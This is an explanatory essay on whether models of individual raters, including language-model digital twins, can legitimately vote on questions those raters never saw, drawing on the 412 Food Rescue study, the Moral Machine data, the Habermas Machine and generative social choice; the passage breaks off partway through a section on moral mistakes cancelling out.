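# Can models of individual raters legitimately vote on questions those raters never saw?

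## What it means for a model to vote in a person's place

Virtual democracy is a way of making group decisions without holding a fresh vote on each one. A computer program uses each member's past judgments to learn how that member tends to choose. When a new decision comes up, the program predicts what each member would choose and counts the predictions as votes. Computer scientists developed the method for decisions that come up too often or too fast to consult the people concerned. Online consultation platforms now use related methods, and researchers have proposed virtual democracy for citizens' choices on policy and shareholders' votes at company meetings. The members may never have seen the question, and whether the result can still be the group's own decision remains in dispute. The dispute is partly about engineering and partly about democratic theory.

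### A donation and the models that rank its recipients

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from grocery stores and other donors that have food about to expire. For each donation, it picks a recipient from hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries and shelters, and a volunteer drives the food there. Choosing the nearest recipient saves the volunteer a long trip, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so routinely doing this leaves poorer neighbourhoods short. Dispatchers made these matches by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to let the people affected settle this trade-off. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff built models of their own views, and the models voted on where the food should go.

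The procedure, which Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, set out in general form, goes like this in the charity's case:

1. Researchers collect judgments. Each participant sees a donation and two possible recipients, picks one, and does this roughly 100 times. The screen shows seven features of each recipient, including its distance from the donor and when it last received food. A person whose recorded judgments serve this purpose is a *rater*.
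2. From one rater's judgments a program learns a *rater model*, a model of that person's preferences. Here it is a list of weights, $\beta_i$ for rater $i$, with one number per feature, fitted to reproduce the rater's choices as well as possible. A recipient with features $x$ gets the score $\beta_i \cdot x$, which is each feature times its weight, added up.
3. A real donation arrives. Each rater model scores the available recipients and sorts them, which gives a predicted ranking for each rater. The choice that a rater model outputs on a question its rater has not answered is a *predicted vote*.
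4. A *voting rule*, meaning any procedure that turns individual rankings or votes into one collective result, combines the predicted rankings into a single list.

Once the model exists, the rater need not be present, or even know that a donation has come in.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual democracy from two other ways of building a collective rule from many people's judgments. Developers of language models have commonly pooled everyone's judgments and fitted one model to them. Some researchers instead learn a model for each person, but then merge the models, usually by averaging their weights, and use only the merged one. Virtual democracy keeps each person's model separate until the votes are counted, so a volunteer at the food charity could check how their own model ranked the options for last Tuesday's bread.

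### From a parenthesis to language models

The suggestion that models might vote dates from 2017, when Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues asked in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* how a machine could handle moral choices on which people disagree, such as which patient should get a kidney. One option, mentioned in a parenthesis, was "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Another was to use only the values that everyone shares.

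*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that uses models of individual raters to make decisions for self-driving cars. It draws on answers that 1.3 million people gave on the Moral Machine website. Running every rater's model would take too long when a car has a split second to decide, so the system combines the models into a single summary beforehand. Kahng and colleagues had few voters and no need for a fast decision, so they dropped the summary and had each model rank the options in every new case. They called this approach virtual democracy.

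Both systems can rank only options that someone has already described in a fixed list of features. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can take an option as a written sentence. Procaccia's Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) still teaches the framework as data collection, learning and aggregation, with the food charity as the example, and then introduces language models for alternatives that nobody foresaw. Much recent work uses *digital twins*, language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such twins on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programmes. The twins had to predict choices that the researchers had held back. Gudiño-Rosero traces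 the idea behind the experiment to César Hidalgo in 2018. With the help of software, citizens could have a say on individual policies, whereas an election offers them only bundles.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) moved from experiment to a public platform, which they describe in *Habermolt*. On their site, a language-model agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions while the user is away, writing an opinion and ranking candidate statements. The site had 159 agents and 140 discussions when they wrote the paper.

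People have long wanted to know the public's will without asking the whole public. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, place the new tools in a line with opinion polls and with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer briefly interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. But a poll uses some people's answers to estimate how other people would answer the same question, whereas a rater model uses one person's answers to estimate how that person would answer other questions.

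### Counting the predicted votes

Even perfect predictions would not fix the result, because the result also depends on the voting rule. The food charity's system uses the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it and sums the points over all voters. With $m$ options and $n$ voters, if voter $i$ puts option $x$ in position $p_i(x)$, the score of $x$ is

$$B(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(m-p_i(x)\bigr).$$

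Revel and Pénigaud give a small example with seven voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | b, c, a | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Under plurality, which counts only first places, option a wins with four voters out of seven. Under the Borda count, b wins by 9 points to 8. Both counts are correct. A majority prefers a to b, but three voters put a last and nobody puts b last, which affects the Borda count but not plurality.

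Somebody therefore has to choose the rule. The rater models cannot, because the raters judged recipients and not ways of counting. A close result is also sensitive to small prediction errors. Suppose the model of the seventh voter swaps the last two options and predicts c, a, b where the voter would have said c, b, a. Option a now has 9 points and b has 8, so the winner changes. Under plurality, the same error would not change the result.

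### How new a question can be

Predicting a rater's vote on any question they never saw risks *extrapolation error*, which is prediction error that arises because the new question differs from those the model learned from. The risk varies widely from question to question.

The mildest case is a new combination of familiar features. No rater at the food charity has compared these two pantries on this particular day, but every rater has weighed distance against need. Noothigattu and colleagues designed their models to cover every alternative that the features can describe, an infinite number if a feature such as age can take any value. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) applies the same logic to people who miss a round of voting. A program uses a voter's past approvals to estimate how much weight the voter gives to objectives such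 as cost and efficiency, then enters predicted approvals in the voter's absence. This approach assumes that the weights hold steady from one case to the next and that the list of features leaves out nothing important. The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues chose the features that stakeholders mentioned most often and for which they had reliable data. They deliberately left out the type of organisation, for fear of prompting biased answers, so a rater who would always put a shelter ahead of an after-school programme cannot convey that to the model.

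Predicting someone's response to a new statement on a familiar subject is harder. On consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write proposals and vote for or against those of others, and no one can read them all. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) assembled four consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million votes, or around eleven votes per participant. Predicting the votes that participants did not cast is called *preference inference*. The proposals need not share a fixed list of features, so a model may have only their wording to go on, and a new proposal can raise considerations that earlier ones did not. For example, a vote for more cycle lanes does not show whether the voter would give up parking spaces to make room for them.

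The hardest case is a new subject. A Habermolt agent may enter a discussion on a topic its user has never mentioned to it if it judges that its general notes on the user are enough. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) warn that a language model tuned on an investor's decisions about environmental and social proposals might fail to generalise to other domains. They also imagine an investor who backs climate measures in general but makes exceptions for the industry they work in. That exception can go unnoticed until a proposal affects that industry. A system may fall under more than one of these cases, since the same twin can face both easy and very hard questions.

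### The right to decide, and the power to bind

*Legitimacy* here means a decision procedure's right to decide for a group. *Perceived legitimacy* means people's acceptance of the procedure. The two can differ, since people may accept a rigged election that they believe is fair, or reject a fair one because their side lost.

Writers on virtual democracy do not always distinguish between people's acceptance of a system and the system's right to decide. Lee and colleagues explain legitimacy with the sociologist Max Weber's remark that systems exercising authority "are lent prestige", which is about how people regard a system. They also say that a policy is legitimate when those under it "have good reason to support it", which is about whether their support would be justified. Interviews and surveys measure acceptance directly, but they give only indirect evidence about the right to decide,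 because a participant's trust may rest on a wrong idea of what the models do.

How strong a right the system needs depends on whether its output is advisory or binding. In *advisory* use, a person or body with its own authority receives the count and may depart from it. In *binding* use, the count determines the decision. The software at 412 Food Rescue gives staff a ranked list with explanations, and Procaccia's lecture presents it as a decision support tool. Yet Kahng and colleagues, writing about the same collaboration, describe the goal as an algorithm that would automatically make the charity's most frequent decisions. The models and the Borda count could be the same in both uses, but a dispatcher could reject the result only if it were advisory.

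Fulay and colleagues propose using a language model's predictions of investors' views to decide how mutual funds vote, which is clearly a binding use. Mutual funds hold shares on behalf of many small investors and vote those shares at company meetings. The model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a given motion. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the money, add up the results, and either split its votes in proportion to the total or cast them all for the majority's side.

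In practice, advice can come close to being a decision. A dispatcher with 100 donations to place has little time to second-guess a ranking. Lequeu and colleagues point out that inferred votes on consultation platforms help determine which opinion groups and proposals officials see. An official can hardly overrule a summary in favor of a proposal it left out. Revel and Pénigaud still treat the distinction between advisory and binding use as decisive. They would use computed pictures of the collective will to guide the public, but they call binding use "profoundly disempowering".

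### Two views of a predicted vote

On one view, a model may vote in its rater's place if it reliably chooses as the rater would. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) makes this standard exact by defining digital representation as the simulation of a person's behaviour so that the decision mechanism yields equivalent outcomes. If the group reaches the decision it would have reached by asking everyone, its members seem to have lost only the chore of answering. Kahng and colleagues likewise treat consulting the voters every time as the ideal and the models as a proxy for it.

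The opposing view is that a prediction, however accurate, is not a vote, because voting is something a person does. Revel and Pénigaud stress that voters determine for themselves how their preferences enter the count, under rules that everyone can see and understand. They hold that political legitimacy rests on informed consent and on authorisation that people can withdraw. They add that people cannot give informed consent to a process they cannot follow, or hold a language model responsible for its outputs.

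The disagreement is about four questions. The first is how often models match their raters on questions the raters never answered, especially when the subject is new. The second is whether the remaining errors cancel in the total or mostly favour one side. Conitzer and colleagues expected individual people's moral mistakes to be "washed out in the aggregate", but mistakes that many models share would not cancel. The third is whether a rater has a preference before someone asks, since a model cannot be right about an opinion that does not yet exist. The fourth is whether accuracy alone could authorise a model to vote in someone's place, or whether that requires some act by the person. If models predict poorly, or their errors mostly favour one side, the favourable view fails by its own standard. Accurate prediction would not refute the opposing view, which rests mostly on doubts about prior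 preferences and about authority.

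## How rater models are built and where they already decide

A program can build a rater model from a hundred choices between pairs, a history of ratings, or a paragraph in the rater's own words. The form of these judgments largely determines what kind of model the program can fit and which new questions the model can answer.

### A weighted sum plus noise

The simplest rater model in use is the *linear random-utility model*, which Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to each visitor to the Moral Machine website. It gives option $x$ a utility for rater $i$ of

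$$U_i(x)=\beta_i\cdot x+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\left(0,\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The first term is the weighted sum of features that the food charity's models also use. The second is random noise, drawn separately for each option from a normal distribution with variance one half. It allows for the fact that people sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it also covers whatever the features leave out. The rater picks the option with the higher utility. Since the difference between two such draws has variance 1, the chance that the rater prefers $x$ to $z$ is

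$$P(x\succ z)=\Phi\bigl(\beta_i\cdot(x-z)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Suppose a rater at the food charity has weights of −1 per 10 km of distance and +0.5 per unit of need. A pantry 10 km away with need 3 scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. A shelter 20 km away with need 4 scores −2 + 2 = 0. The difference is 0.5, so the model gives a Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% chance that this rater would pick the pantry. If the shelter's need rose to 5, the scores would be equal and the chance would fall to 50%.

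A designer must then decide how to turn the 69% into a vote. The food charity's system sorts recipients by score, so the pantry gets this rater's whole vote, just as it would at 99%. Noothigattu and colleagues instead split the vote in proportion to the probabilities, giving 0.69 to the pantry and 0.31 to the shelter.

To find the weights, the program looks for the values that make the rater's recorded choices most probable. If the rater chose $X_j$ over $Z_j$ in the $j$th pair, it maximises

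$$\sum_{j}\log\Phi\bigl(\beta\cdot(X_j-Z_j)\bigr).$$

This function has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on, so fitting is fast enough to repeat for a million people.

Noothigattu and colleagues used simulated voters to test how many comparisons the method needs. They gave 20 voters known weights on ten features and checked how often the learned models elected the same winner from five options as the true weights did. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. With twenty features and 30 comparisons, they matched in only 74.6%. These voters were built to follow the linear model, and real people may not follow it. For example, a rater might refuse to send food more than 30 km, whatever the need. No set of weights can express that refusal, because in a weighted sum a great enough need outweighs any distance.

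### One model for 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups should die. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each option by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The average visitor had made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights in the model.

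The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for an accurate model of a person. They point to later work that improved predictions by assuming everyone's weights come from one common distribution, so each person's answers help to fit everyone else's model. The drawback is that the model of someone who gave few answers depends largely on other people's answers.

The system then merges the individual models by averaging their weights:

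$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i.$$

In an emergency, the car would score each option with $\hat\beta$ and take the highest-scoring one. To see how often merging the models changed the decision, the researchers ran 3,000 test cases and compared this choice with the option that won a Borda count across the separate models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure only the effect of merging, not whether the models matched the people, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in those cases.

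After the merger, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The merged model describes an imaginary electorate in which everyone has the weights $\hat\beta$ and voters differ only by random noise. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in such an electorate the option with the highest score $\hat\beta\cdot x$ wins, or at least ties for first place, under any voting rule with three properties:

- *Anonymity*: the rule treats all voters alike.
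- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all options alike.
- *Monotonicity*: moving a winning option up in some rankings never makes it lose, and never lets a losing option overtake it.

Plurality and the Borda count both qualify, as do most other familiar rules.

The proof compares rankings in pairs. Suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$. Swapping the two in any ranking that puts $a$ above $b$, while leaving everything else in place, never makes the ranking more probable. Noothigattu and colleagues call this relation *swap-dominance* and show that a rule with the three properties cannot elect $b$ without also electing $a$.

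Real electorates often lack this regularity. In the earlier example with seven voters, $a$ won under plurality and $b$ under the Borda count. Four voters ranked the options $a, b, c$ and nobody ranked them $b, a, c$, which favours $a$. But two voters ranked them $b, c, a$ and nobody ranked them $a, c, b$, which favours $b$. Neither option swap-dominates the other, so the theorem does not apply.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the result to weaker kinds of dominance, such as winning a head-to-head majority. They suggest that designers could use the agreement among rules to defend a decision, citing the good properties of every rule that produces it. That defence is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree as a result of averaging, which has already removed the systematic disagreements between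 voters that make the choice of rule matter.

Merging the models does make decisions more consistent. Suppose half of the separate models rank five options $x, u, v, y, w$ and the other half rank them $y, w, x, u, v$. Then $x$ wins under the Borda count. If $u$ and $v$ become unavailable, $y$ wins, although no model's ranking of $x$ and $y$ relative to each other has changed. This cannot happen with a single merged model, since the option with the highest score stays highest when others drop out.

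### What the average leaves out

Averaging weights can overturn a majority. Suppose three raters have weights of +1, +1 and −3 on some feature, and two options differ only by one unit of it. Two of the three raters' models score the option with more of the feature higher, but the average weight is −1/3, so the merged model scores the other option higher. Because the noise in this model has the same size for everyone, raters whose choices are more predictable get larger weights. Averaging therefore gives them more influence, whether or not they care more.

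Averaging can also leave a minority with little say over a long series of decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this on the Moral Machine data. They considered 13 answers per person too few for individual models, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the countries vote. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 100 rounds with options chosen to divide the countries, the combined model picked the option with the most first-choice votes 84% of the time, so equal shares of the training data did not give the countries close to proportional influence.

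Chandak and colleagues would keep the models separate and use voting rules that share out decisions over time. If 40% of voters agree with one another in every round, such a rule ensures that at least one of them approves of at least 40% of the decisions, rounded down, while a simple majority rule could give the group nothing. In the experiment, five rules designed to share out decisions spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries than either the combined model or the simple count. The researchers picked divisive options, so the gap would be smaller where voters mostly agree.

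This guarantee covers the votes the rule receives, so if the models predict the views of the 40% incorrectly, the rule will protect views the group does not hold.

### A learned vector for each rater

Linear models of this sort need someone to choose the features. Other systems learn features from the ratings themselves. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is a small example that already affects what the site's users see. Users write notes on posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, the program assumes that the rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is roughly

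$$v_{un}=m+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $m$ is a constant, $i_u$ reflects how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is in general. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the program infers from the ratings. If $f_n$ is 0.5, the note's predicted rating rises by 0.4 for a user whose $f_u$ is 0.8 and falls by 0.4 for a user at −0.8. The program selects notes with a high $i_n$, so a note is not selected merely because one side likes it.

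The formula can fill in ratings that users never gave. But it doesn't use a note's wording, so it cannot place a new note until some people have rated it. To predict votes on an item no one has rated, a model must also process the item's content.

*Jury learning* adds this step. It is a method for tasks on which the people who label training data disagree, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. Each labeler gets a *vector*, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. Training adjusts these numbers until, combined with a comment's text, they reproduce the labeler's past decisions. The model can then predict how that labeler would judge a comment nobody has labeled.

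*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running the system choose the makeup of the jury, for instance by reserving half the seats for women. The program fills the seats with randomly drawn labelers who fit the description, predicts each one's decision and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages. Repetition reduces the effect of the random draw, but it does not correct errors in how the model predicts a labeler's decisions. The method makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but the person composing the jury makes that choice, not the labelers.

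Researchers now build similar models for training chatbots. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's possible answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. A *personalised* reward model scores answers separately for each annotator. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), each annotator's score for an answer is a weighted sum, as in the food charity's model, of six numbers, one for each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. These numbers are the same for every annotator, so the model has only six weights to learn per person and can work with fewer judgments. However, it can't directly represent an objection on other grounds, such as an answer being dull.

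An accurate personalised model may still have learned little about the person, since many people like the same answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a pooled model, fitted to other people's ratings, as its main baseline. The task is to predict how each of 1,309 people ranked the answers in a held-out conversation. Only the improvement over the pooled model is evidence that a personal model has learned something specific to that person.

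### Language models that work from a rater's own words

A rater model built on a language model can take both the rater's views and the options as ordinary sentences. There are two main ways to build one. In *prompting*, a developer gives an existing language model the rater's answers and asks it to predict the next one, without further training. In *fine-tuning*, the developer first trains the language model further on many people's opinions and rankings. Either way, developers usually use one network for all raters, and only the text supplied with each question makes it a model of a particular person. Digital twins work the same way.

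A short text may leave out a lot, so some researchers have the language model interview the rater first. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested this on Moral Machine dilemmas. Participants talked with the system for about 18 minutes and then judged 50 cases. The resulting models matched an average of 65% of each person's judgments, against 53% for a baseline system. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, because there were only nine participants and the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 27 percentage points.

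### The Habermas Machine

Most of the systems described so far rank options that already exist. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help divided groups find common ground, also writes the options. Rater models then vote on these drafts before anyone in the group sees one.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, typically in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions. A second, the personalised reward model, used each participant's opinion to predict how much that participant would like each draft. The system turned these scores into a predicted ranking for each participant, and a voting rule picked the winning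 draft from the rankings.

The rule was the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft in a head-to-head majority vote wins. If the majorities run in a circle, so that $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the drafts. The developers chose it because adding a near-copy of a draft should not split that draft's support.

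Participants also voted, but only after the simulated elections. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system drafted 16 statements, kept the winner of the simulated election, and repeated this until it had four finalists. The participants then ranked the four, and the Schulze method picked the winner from their rankings. They wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system drafted and selected again. Predicted votes therefore eliminated 60 of 64 drafts in a single round. The participants could reject a bad finalist, but they could not bring back a good draft that their models had voted down.

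Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, say that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed its statements. They also report that the reward model, built on a small and dated language model, did better than a large, state-of-the-art model without special training, and they attribute this to the reward model's fine-tuning on people's actual rankings. These results show that predicted votes helped to find statements people liked, but not that the participants would have eliminated the same 60 drafts.

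The Schulze method's properties hold for any rankings it receives, and in the simulated election those rankings are predictions. Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 account that the fairness of the result depends on the reward model. They argue that the model should be equally accurate for everyone and warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They don't specify how large its errors can be before the system stops being fair.

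Even if the predictions were perfect, minorities could still be outvoted, because the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 100 summaries, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see no difference between the neutral summaries, and slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insulting one, it wins. The original experiments found that minority opinions did influence the winning statements, but this was an average across many groups, so it may not hold for each one.

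Chooi and colleagues propose a stricter test, the *proportional veto core*. Under this test, a group making up 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In general, a group $T$ out of $n$ voters can block a statement if there is a set of alternatives $S$ that every member prefers, and if

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon.$$

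Here $\mu(S)$ is the share of statements the language model would write that belong to $S$, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for sampling. In the example, the minority can block the insult because it prefers the other 99% of statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a statement that no group can block. The number of statements and voters it samples grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the algorithm gets correct answers about voters' preferences. So far they have tested the algorithm on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people.

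In the Habermas Machine, people ranked the final candidate statements themselves, but newer systems can rely on the models for more of the process. On Habermolt, the public platform described earlier, Low and colleagues let each user's agent propose statements as well as rank them. The platform applies the Schulze method to the agents' rankings, and the winning statement is the group's shared position until the rankings change.

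### Generative social choice

A single statement may hide real disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a method for producing a short list of statements, or slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the group. The method uses a language model to write statements that a given number of people would support, and to predict how highly a particular person would rate any statement. The rater model is the part that makes these predictions.

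Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements. The process searches for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 20 of them, judged by the least satisfied person in the group. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, and repeats the search with the other 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement on the slate has about $n/k$ people assigned to it. The slate fails the condition if some group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below that level. In the example, the condition rules out any such group of 20 or more people. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has proposed,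 but it assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly.

Large groups are also difficult to handle because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues show that if people's preferences followed no pattern, a process restricted to small groups could need more requests to the model than is feasible. If preferences have some structure, a random sample of people is enough, and its size does not grow with the population.

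To measure how far a real model falls short of perfect prediction, researchers asked 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024. Each person wrote about their views and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, received the person's written answers and four of the ratings and predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Among pairs of predictions for which the real ratings differed, it put 86.7% in the right order. The statements were new, but the participants had just discussed the subject at length, which makes prediction easier than it would be on a new subject.

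The process then produced five statements about abortion policy. A new sample of 100 people rated them, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step, with no voting process, the figure was 78. The slate therefore represented a population well, though the simpler method came close. The experiment could not show whether the predicted votes were right, because the 100 people whose ratings the model had predicted never saw the final statements.

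A later paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), allows predictions to be wrong, up to a limit. If every predicted rating is within $\beta$ of the true one, and the statements that the language model writes fall short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, the guarantee weakens by $2\beta+\delta$. The factor of two arises because a complaint is based on comparing two ratings, and the predictions of those ratings may be off by $\beta$ in opposite directions. If $\beta$ is half a point and $\delta$ is zero, 20 people could all prefer another statement by as much as one point and the guarantee would still hold. The paper also proves that no algorithm working from equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a smaller loss.

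The limit $\beta$ applies to the largest prediction error, but GPT-4o's 0.93 was an average error. Its largest error must have been at least that big, so the guarantee would weaken by at least 1.86 points on a scale from 0 to 6. That is nearly the distance between a statement that captures someone's view "well" and one that captures it "excellently". The slate may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

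For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements other participants wrote. Participants would adopt the slate only if these real votes revealed no group of $n/k$ people with a justified complaint.

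## The case for letting the models vote

People who would let models vote tend to see voting as a way to reach decisions that suit the people affected. In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) writes that "voting is a means" and that popular rule is good because it makes government more likely to follow people's preferences. Anyone who agrees can welcome a model that follows those preferences better than the available alternatives do. Lee and colleagues write that models voting side by side work "like a group of people making a decision together".

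Four arguments support letting the models vote, and each depends on its own premise. One starts from the number of decisions, and another from the hope that many people's moral mistakes cancel out. A third is about voters who cannot be present, and the fourth is about what it takes to represent somebody.

### Decisions too frequent to put to people

A group can vote on a few questions a year, but not on 100 donations a day. Unless models vote for the members, a dispatcher decides or a program applies a rule that its developers chose. The alternative to a predicted vote is therefore no vote, so even a rough model gives people more say than they would otherwise have. Lee and colleagues add that small decisions matter in bulk. One delivery of bread may seem trivial, but over months the deliveries determine which neighbourhoods get food and how far volunteers drive.

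Their study at 412 Food Rescue is the fullest test of this argument. Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Nobody who eats the food took part, because the charity had no contact details for these people and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries work. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them.

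Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of recipients, and a program learned a first model from their answers. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for features such as travel time and poverty rate. Writing rules made some of them notice that they had been inconsistent. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen people then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

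Participants answered 50 new comparisons to test the models. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched between 56% and 94% of answers, averaging 83%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%, and guessing would average 50%. A researcher then showed each participant both models under neutral labels and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model, and five chose their own rules. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, preferred rules that matched 76% of his answers to a learned model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case reactions.

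Eight participants left before this check, but their models still voted. They held about a fifth of the total voting weight.

Participants helped set those weights. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and their suggested shares averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members, so each staff member's model cast about 15 of every 100 votes and each donor's cast fewer than two. The researchers had already picked the Borda count as the voting rule. Participants generally liked it, although three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative.

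Lee and colleagues then ran the 23 models on 1,760 donations the charity received between March and August 2018, and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one takes all) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-favoured half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
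| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had, and sent more of it to poor areas, while also shortening the drives. But the dispatchers were easy to improve on. Their lopsided distribution came from convenience and from remembering the organisations they had called recently, not from a deliberate policy. Picking recipients at random lowered the inequality figure further, to 32, though it didn't favour poorer areas. The researchers did not test a simple formula that one manager might have written using the same features, so the results are better evidence for using a consistent rule than for letting people's models vote on it.

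Participants' comments support the voting more directly. All said including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and raised their trust in it. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Another still considered the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. She had put a lot of work into her own model and could not tell whether the others had done the same.

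Almost everyone was glad that a human dispatcher would make the final choice. A staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them. So the participants approved of an advisory system, and their comments are weak evidence of whether they would have accepted a binding one.

The voting part of the system does not appear to have stayed in use. Lee and colleagues had planned to deploy it next. Some time after October 2023, the charity did begin using a ranked list of suggested recipients, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the study's lead author. According to *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, by Food Rescue Hero, the platform that supplies the tool, the software removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have gone without a donation for a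 while. The account does not mention stakeholder models or votes. The need for help has meanwhile grown. Raman, Tang and colleagues report in *RescueLens* that an organiser at the charity said 800 recipients and 500 donors were too many to keep up with.

So the stakeholders could have had both help and a say without predicted votes. They could have met, argued about the weights in their models and adopted one list to use for every donation. Legislatures handle frequent decisions in much the same way, by voting once on a general rule. The argument from frequency applies only when cases vary too much for any agreed rule to cover, and in those cases a model trained on past judgments also has the least information to go on. The argument doesn't apply to rare and weighty decisions, because there is time to ask people.

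### Moral mistakes that might cancel

Conitzer and colleagues hoped that combining many people's moral views would remove individual errors. A participant from one of the charity's recipient organisations similarly said the algorithm would be fair only "if you took the average of everybody", since her own experience was just one among many.

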